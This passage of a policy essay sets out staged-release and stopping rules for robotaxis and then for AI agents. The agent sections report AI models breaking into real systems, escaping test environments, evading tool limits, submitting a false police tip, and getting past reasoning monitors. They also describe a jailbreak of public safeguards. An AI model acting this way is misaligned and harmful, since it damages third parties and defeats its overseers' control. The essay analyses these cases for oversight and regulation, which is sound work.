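The decision therefore depends mostly on the safety case. It must cover at least 14 areas, and the DMV evaluates its substance, with outside technical help if necessary, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV has to be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk", but the rules don't define that phrase, so neither a company nor its critics can know in advance how much evidence is enough.

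The DMV can also limit a fleet's size, territory, speed and weather when public safety requires it. These limits are the right tools for expanding in steps, but the rules present them as responses to trouble. Approvals can be very broad. In August 2026 the state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services separately, cleared Waymo to operate in the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. The DMV had approved the same areas almost nine months earlier. Maxwell reports that Waymo promised to expand gradually, so the state left the size of each step to the company.

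The federal government decides even less. NHTSA can investigate crashes and oversee recalls, but it only encourages companies to publish safety assessments and doesn't approve or comment on them. Its crash-reporting order still doesn't require companies to report mileage. In 2025 the agency said a proposed rule might require them to report miles and fleet size, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. Until companies have to report both, their safety claims have "no common yardstick," as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) put it.

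#### The physicians' letter

In May 2026, Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol organised a letter from 20 clinicians, including a former US surgeon general. Doximity's *An Open Letter from the Medical Community on America’s Road Deaths* asks Congress and NHTSA to make every operator report its crash rates per mile and where its cars drive. It also asks for independent audits to check these figures against police reports, insurance claims and medical records. It argues that states and cities should replace unwarranted barriers with rules that encourage deployment where the data support it. The signatories name New York, Massachusetts, Washington state, Minnesota and Washington, D.C., as places that have blocked driverless cars or are trying to.

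They also want planning for people who drive for a living and continued spending on safer streets and public transport. This answers part of Zipper's complaint, since they don't treat robotaxis as a substitute for other measures.

The letter is more convincing about data than about deployment. It says the evidence "has reached a threshold we cannot responsibly ignore", but doesn't say what the threshold is or how fast a fleet should grow after passing it. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* points out that Waymo employees wrote the main study the letter cites. Slotkin told Axios that neither organiser is paid for this advocacy or has a financial interest in a driverless-car company. The insurers' later study makes the reliance on Waymo less of a problem, but the signatories are right to want audits.

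#### An independent committee

Regulators have their own bias, toward delay. Officials who approve a fleet may lose their jobs after a terrible crash, while nobody can identify the people who died because officials waited. A committee like those that monitor medical trials would be less exposed to this pressure and would own no shares in the company. It could include a statistician, a crash investigator, a software safety engineer, a trauma doctor and someone who represents road workers or pedestrians.

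The committee should also consider the total expansion across the country. In September 2026, Waymo began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the same time (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Each state might reasonably approve a small expansion while nobody considers the total, and a fault in shared software could affect all of them.

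The best arrangement is probably for the company to make the safety case, the committee to recommend a step, and the regulator to decide. Voters can hold a regulator responsible, which they can't do with a panel of experts. The company should always be free to go more slowly than the regulator allows.

### A model expansion plan

This plan is for a company whose record elsewhere already passes the test for serious crashes and that wants to enter a new city with familiar roads and weather. It assumes that each car drives 4,000 miles a month and that human crash rates match the averages in Waymo's current cities. E is the always-valid test with *r* set to 0.5.

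1. Before the first driverless ride, the regulator publishes the deciding outcome, the local benchmark, the vetoes and the halt triggers. Independent engineers review the safety case, including the number of cars that could fail together.

2. The fleet starts with 100 cars and can double after each stage, which lasts at least three months.

| Stage | Cars | Total local miles by the end | Evidence needed to double |
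|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.2 million | No veto or halt trigger |
| 2 | 200 | 3.6 million | E of at least 20 for injury crashes |
| 3 | 400 | 8.4 million | The same, with the newest miles also checked separately |
| 4 | 800 | 18 million | The same, and a successful practice withdrawal of the whole fleet |
| 5 | 1,600 | 37 million | E of at least 20 for serious-injury-or-worse crashes |

3. Before each doubling, the company shows that its remote staff and networks can handle twice the current load, including during a power cut.

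4. The company reports every crash and all its miles, with empty miles listed separately. Any crash that sends someone to hospital counts as serious until the police report arrives.

5. The committee makes its recommendation two weeks before the end of a stage, and the regulator decides by the end. If the regulator misses the deadline, the committee's recommendation takes effect.

6. Freeways, snow and new vehicles each need their own approval. The company can't introduce one of them in the same stage as a doubling.

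7. If a veto applies, the fleet returns to its previous size until the company has fixed the problem, unless a halt trigger requires more. The city keeps its existing bus and taxi services through stage 5.

8. The regulator publishes the data, the committee's recommendation and its own reasons on the day it decides.

If the cars are as safe as Waymo's record suggests, the plan would prevent five or six fewer serious crashes in the first year than allowing all 1,600 cars on the first day. All five stages together would add about a seventh to Waymo's total miles, so if the catastrophe rate were at its 95 percent upper bound, the expected number of catastrophes over those added miles would be about 0.4.

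## Applying the rules to general-purpose AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as browsing the web, running code or sending email. A company could make Slotkin's argument for its agent by saying that people use it millions of times a day, that nearly all of those uses go well, and that delay keeps a useful tool from people who need it. To test that argument with a stopping rule, a regulator needs a count of uses, a defined harm, a comparison with human performance, a way to detect harm quickly, and a system that stays the same. General-purpose agents meet few of these requirements, whereas Waymo's record meets most of them. An agent with one narrow job can do much better than a general-purpose one.

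### Checking agents against the requirements

#### A count of uses

The number of AI incidents that reach the news depends on how often AI causes harm, how much people use it, and how readily they notice and report the harm. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these factors. For driverless cars, they could divide incidents by the miles that companies report to California. For deepfakes, they had no count of uses, so they relied on the number of bookmarks for eight popular deepfake programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

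Companies that run agents keep logs, so they can count uses more directly, but the rate depends heavily on which uses they include. Anthropic, which makes Claude, disclosed four incidents in 2026 in which Claude broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the result of that test, and the other figures in the table come from Anthropic's assessment of the four break-ins.

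| Runs examined | Runs with unauthorised actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests of Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet | 6 of 141,000 | 1 in 24,000 |
| A wider search that included other tests and training | 7 of 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

The last rate is so low largely because Claude had no opportunity to break into anything in most of those 481 million transcripts. Using it would be like counting a robotaxi's parked hours as driving time. A regulator should ask how often an agent was in a position to do the harm, just as NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses its cars had met.

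#### A defined harm

AI agents have no common severity scale like the one police use to grade crash injuries. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts one set of cases into four groups. Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data, and used URL-shortening services to evade the limits on a tool. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. If a regulator counts all of these equally, using a shortened URL to evade a tool's limits weighs as much as running unauthorised commands on someone else's server, but if it counts only serious damage, it will have almost no cases to count.

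An event's classification can also change. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic concluded that Claude had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It therefore reclassified the incidents as misalignment, meaning that the model itself had behaved in ways its developers did not intend.

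#### A human comparison

Waymo's cars replace human drivers, whose crash rate researchers can estimate. Agents are harder to compare with people because they often do work that no person would have done. OpenAI, for example, set 10,000 agents to work on one mathematics problem, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Nobody has an error rate for a human team of that size to compare them with.

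For a model that is good at hacking, the useful comparison is with what attackers could do without it. That baseline changes whenever another company releases a similar model. The comparison is much easier for routine office work, because employers already have people doing it and can measure their mistakes.

#### Prompt detection

One of the forms Claude submitted was a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, in July 2026. The tip ended up marked as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Other delays range from minutes to months:

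| Event | Time until the company noticed |
|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent contacted an outside chatbot during training, September 2026 | 15 minutes |
| Contractors used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, spring 2026 | Several weeks |
| Claude submitted the false police tip, July 2026 | About two months |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real system, January 2026 | About seven months |

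Anthropic learned about the contractors from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company found the January break-in only in August, after its first search had missed it.

Delays like these matter more when use is growing. Suppose use of an agent doubles every two months and the company takes seven months to find a serious incident. A record with no serious incidents then covers only about 9 percent of the uses it appears to cover, because the rest are less than seven months old. With a two-month delay, it covers half. A regulator can correct for this by counting only uses old enough for any harm to have been found, but most of those will involve an outdated model.

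Detection is improving. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they take effect and alerts a person. But Anthropic also tested a different set of monitors, which read the model's written reasoning, on the old incidents, and these missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model had written that its environment was simulated, and the monitors accepted this. Crash counts don't have this weakness, because an impact triggers an airbag regardless of what the driving software concludes.

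#### A system that stays the same

Anthropic rebuilt parts of the incidents as tests for several models. In one test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but it also means one model's record is a poor guide to the next model's behaviour. A company can also change an agent's behaviour without changing the model. An agent that gains access to a customer's email is operating under new conditions, as a robotaxi is when it starts using freeways.

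### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. The organisations used it to find flaws in their software. This limited release looks like the first stage of an expansion plan, and it produced good evidence of benefit. By June, Mythos had found 23,019 issues, including 6,202 of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026).

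*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's technical report on Mythos Preview, says that monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in less than 0.01 percent of its responses. A rate just under that would still mean nearly 100,000 cases in a billion responses.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The wider release depended on those safeguards, but neither the flaws Mythos had found nor the monitoring of its behaviour could show how well they would withstand people trying to defeat them, because careful organisations that want to fix their own software are not representative of the public.

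Someone got past the safeguards within a few days. Amazon's security team reported a jailbreak, a way around them, to the White House. On 12 June the government barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

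A single jailbreak can justify a halt if it exposes a severe enough fault. But *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites an Anthropic source who said officials gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models and no details of the threat. *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries, some of whose members were presumably using the models for defence. With a halt rule agreed before launch, everyone would have known what kind of jailbreak would trigger a withdrawal and what Anthropic had to fix before the models could come back.

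### Why evidence about a model expires

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the safeguards or the alignment training. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's report.

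An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited can be sound but quickly become outdated. The risk is the chance that a model seriously attempts something catastrophic multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose these are 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000, so the risk is 1 in 100,000. If the next model is just as likely to try but succeeds 1 time in 100, the risk is 1 in 1,000. Both models would almost certainly have records without a catastrophe, and we couldn't predict the hundredfold increase in risk from the older model's record.

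A more capable agent can do more damage when it goes wrong. Waymo's cars don't have an equivalent problem, because a better driving system is generally safer. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

The models are also improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, a risk report is as outdated after six months as it would previously have been after a year. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models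 of 15 July had been low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

This kind of reassurance should therefore expire. A regulator could accept it for three months, or until a model passes a named capability test, whichever comes first. METR (2026) prefers periodic assessments of a whole company to a single check when it releases a model. Periodic assessments would also cover models that only the company's staff use. Three months may still be too long. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to confidently bound the risk even over months.

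### Pausing and restarting without a number

In July 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited that incident and preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's highest category of hacking ability. OpenAI paused part of Astra's training for two weeks.

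The next halt followed the September incident in the table of delays. A training agent had exploited a flaw in the network's address system to send questions to an outside chatbot. A person began checking three minutes after the monitoring system detected this, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

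OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) describes different protections for research, staff use and public release. A model has to pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. OpenAI has published no statistical boundary for halting or restarting. It didn't need one to halt, since a single escape was reason enough. The restart is harder for outsiders to judge because they know that OpenAI made repairs but not what level of evidence it required before resuming.

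OpenAI could publish such a level. It already has its strongest models try to break out of containment. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent attempts without an escape would suggest that fewer than one in 1,000 succeeds. A single model may well keep trying the same few ideas, so OpenAI would need more than 3,000 attempts, including some by people and other companies' models.

For now, the evidence is mostly arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI has also proposed shared safety checks that companies would have to pass before building more capable systems, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the exact threshold is undecided. Anthropic paused some training and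 moved staff to security work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. Setting those criteria is a step towards a proper halt rule, and publishing them would be another.

### Attackers and worst cases

The tests for Waymo assume that crashes happen independently at a roughly constant rate, but misuse doesn't follow that pattern. If safeguards block 99.9 percent of attempts, someone who can make 1,000 different attempts has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. That person can then post the method online, and the rate of misuse can jump overnight. A year of harmless use by ordinary people provides little evidence about whether the safeguards would stop such a person. Skilled testers who try to break the safeguards with a fixed budget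 of time and money would provide better evidence, and a company should repeat the testing whenever it changes the safeguards.

The worst case is a problem even without attackers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic risks, and Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. None of the incidents described here came close to that threshold.

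Suppose each use of an agent is worth $1 to society. A disaster costing $1 billion would outweigh the benefit if it happened more than once in a billion uses. By the rule of three, it would take about 3 billion uses without a disaster to rule this out. A popular agent might reach that number. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, it would take about 3 trillion uses, and the company would almost certainly have replaced the model by then. The evidence of safety therefore has to come mainly from limits on what the agent can access and tests of whether those limits hold, rather than from its record of use.

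### A trial for a customer-service agent

Stopping rules work better when an agent has one job, limited access and logged results. In MASAI, researchers ran a randomised trial of AI in breast screening, and a company could run one for agents that handle customer service or routine coding.

Suppose an electricity supplier wants an agent to answer billing questions and make small corrections to accounts. It randomly assigns customers to the agent or to human staff, and keeps each customer in the same group throughout the trial. If the agent passes a case to a person, any later mistake still counts against the agent's group. Otherwise the agent could improve its results by handing over every difficult case. The supplier keeps the model, instructions and tools unchanged until the trial ends.

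The endpoint is a serious error, which means a wrong charge, a wrongly refused refund or false information that costs the customer at least $50. Auditors check each case 30 days after it closes, using records that don't reveal who handled it. Complaints would be a worse endpoint, because customers might complain more or less readily about a machine.

If staff make serious errors with 2 percent of customers and the agent with 1 percent, 10,000 customers in each group would produce about 300 errors, more than Liu and Garrison's minimum of about 250. Auditing all 20,000 cases at ten minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for two people.

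The supplier plans five looks, one after every 60 errors, and uses the O'Brien-Fleming boundary. With equal groups, *z* is roughly the difference in errors divided by the square root of the total, so the boundary is the same difference at every look. The agent passes if staff have made at least 36 more serious errors than it has.

| Errors so far | Smallest lead that passes (staff / agent) | Apparent reduction |
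|---|---|---|
| 60 | 48 / 12 | 75% |
| 120 | 78 / 42 | 46% |
| 180 | 108 / 72 | 33% |
| 240 | 138 / 102 | 26% |
| 300 | 168 / 132 | 21% |

An agent that really halves the error rate would typically have made 40 errors to the human staff's 80 by the second look, after about 4,000 customers in each group. The supplier could then give the agent a larger share of customers, while still sending some to human staff at random to measure the benefit more accurately.

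Some harms should stop the trial the first time they happen. The agent might show one customer's data to another, change an account without authority, work around a restriction, or fail to alert staff that a customer who relies on medical equipment is about to lose power. Even if the agent served 10,000 customers without a data leak, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 leaks among a million customers. The company should prevent leaks by giving the agent access to only one account at a time.

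A software company could run a similar trial by randomly assigning routine bug fixes to an agent or a programmer, then counting the changes from each that cause an outage or need to be undone within 30 days. Security flaws are harder to count because they can go unnoticed for years, so the company would also need separate security reviews.

### Should good results speed up release?

If the supplier handles 100,000 customers a month and the agent prevents one serious error per 100 customers, each month of delay allows about 1,000 avoidable errors. That is a strong reason to expand quickly once the agent has passed. A similar argument supports giving defenders early access to models like Mythos, because attackers may find the same software flaws while companies wait. Companies can also withdraw a model within hours if it runs on their own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

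But withdrawing a model doesn't undo the harm it has already done. In one of the four break-ins, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The people who ran those systems had not agreed to take part in a test. And if a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, nobody can recall the copies.

The objection to faster release is therefore much stronger for a general-purpose agent than for the electricity company's billing agent. A successful billing trial is a good reason to let the same agent handle more billing questions, but not to give the underlying model unrestricted internet access or release it to people who will try to misuse it. Even at the electricity company, the agent should have to pass a new trial before it can disconnect customers.
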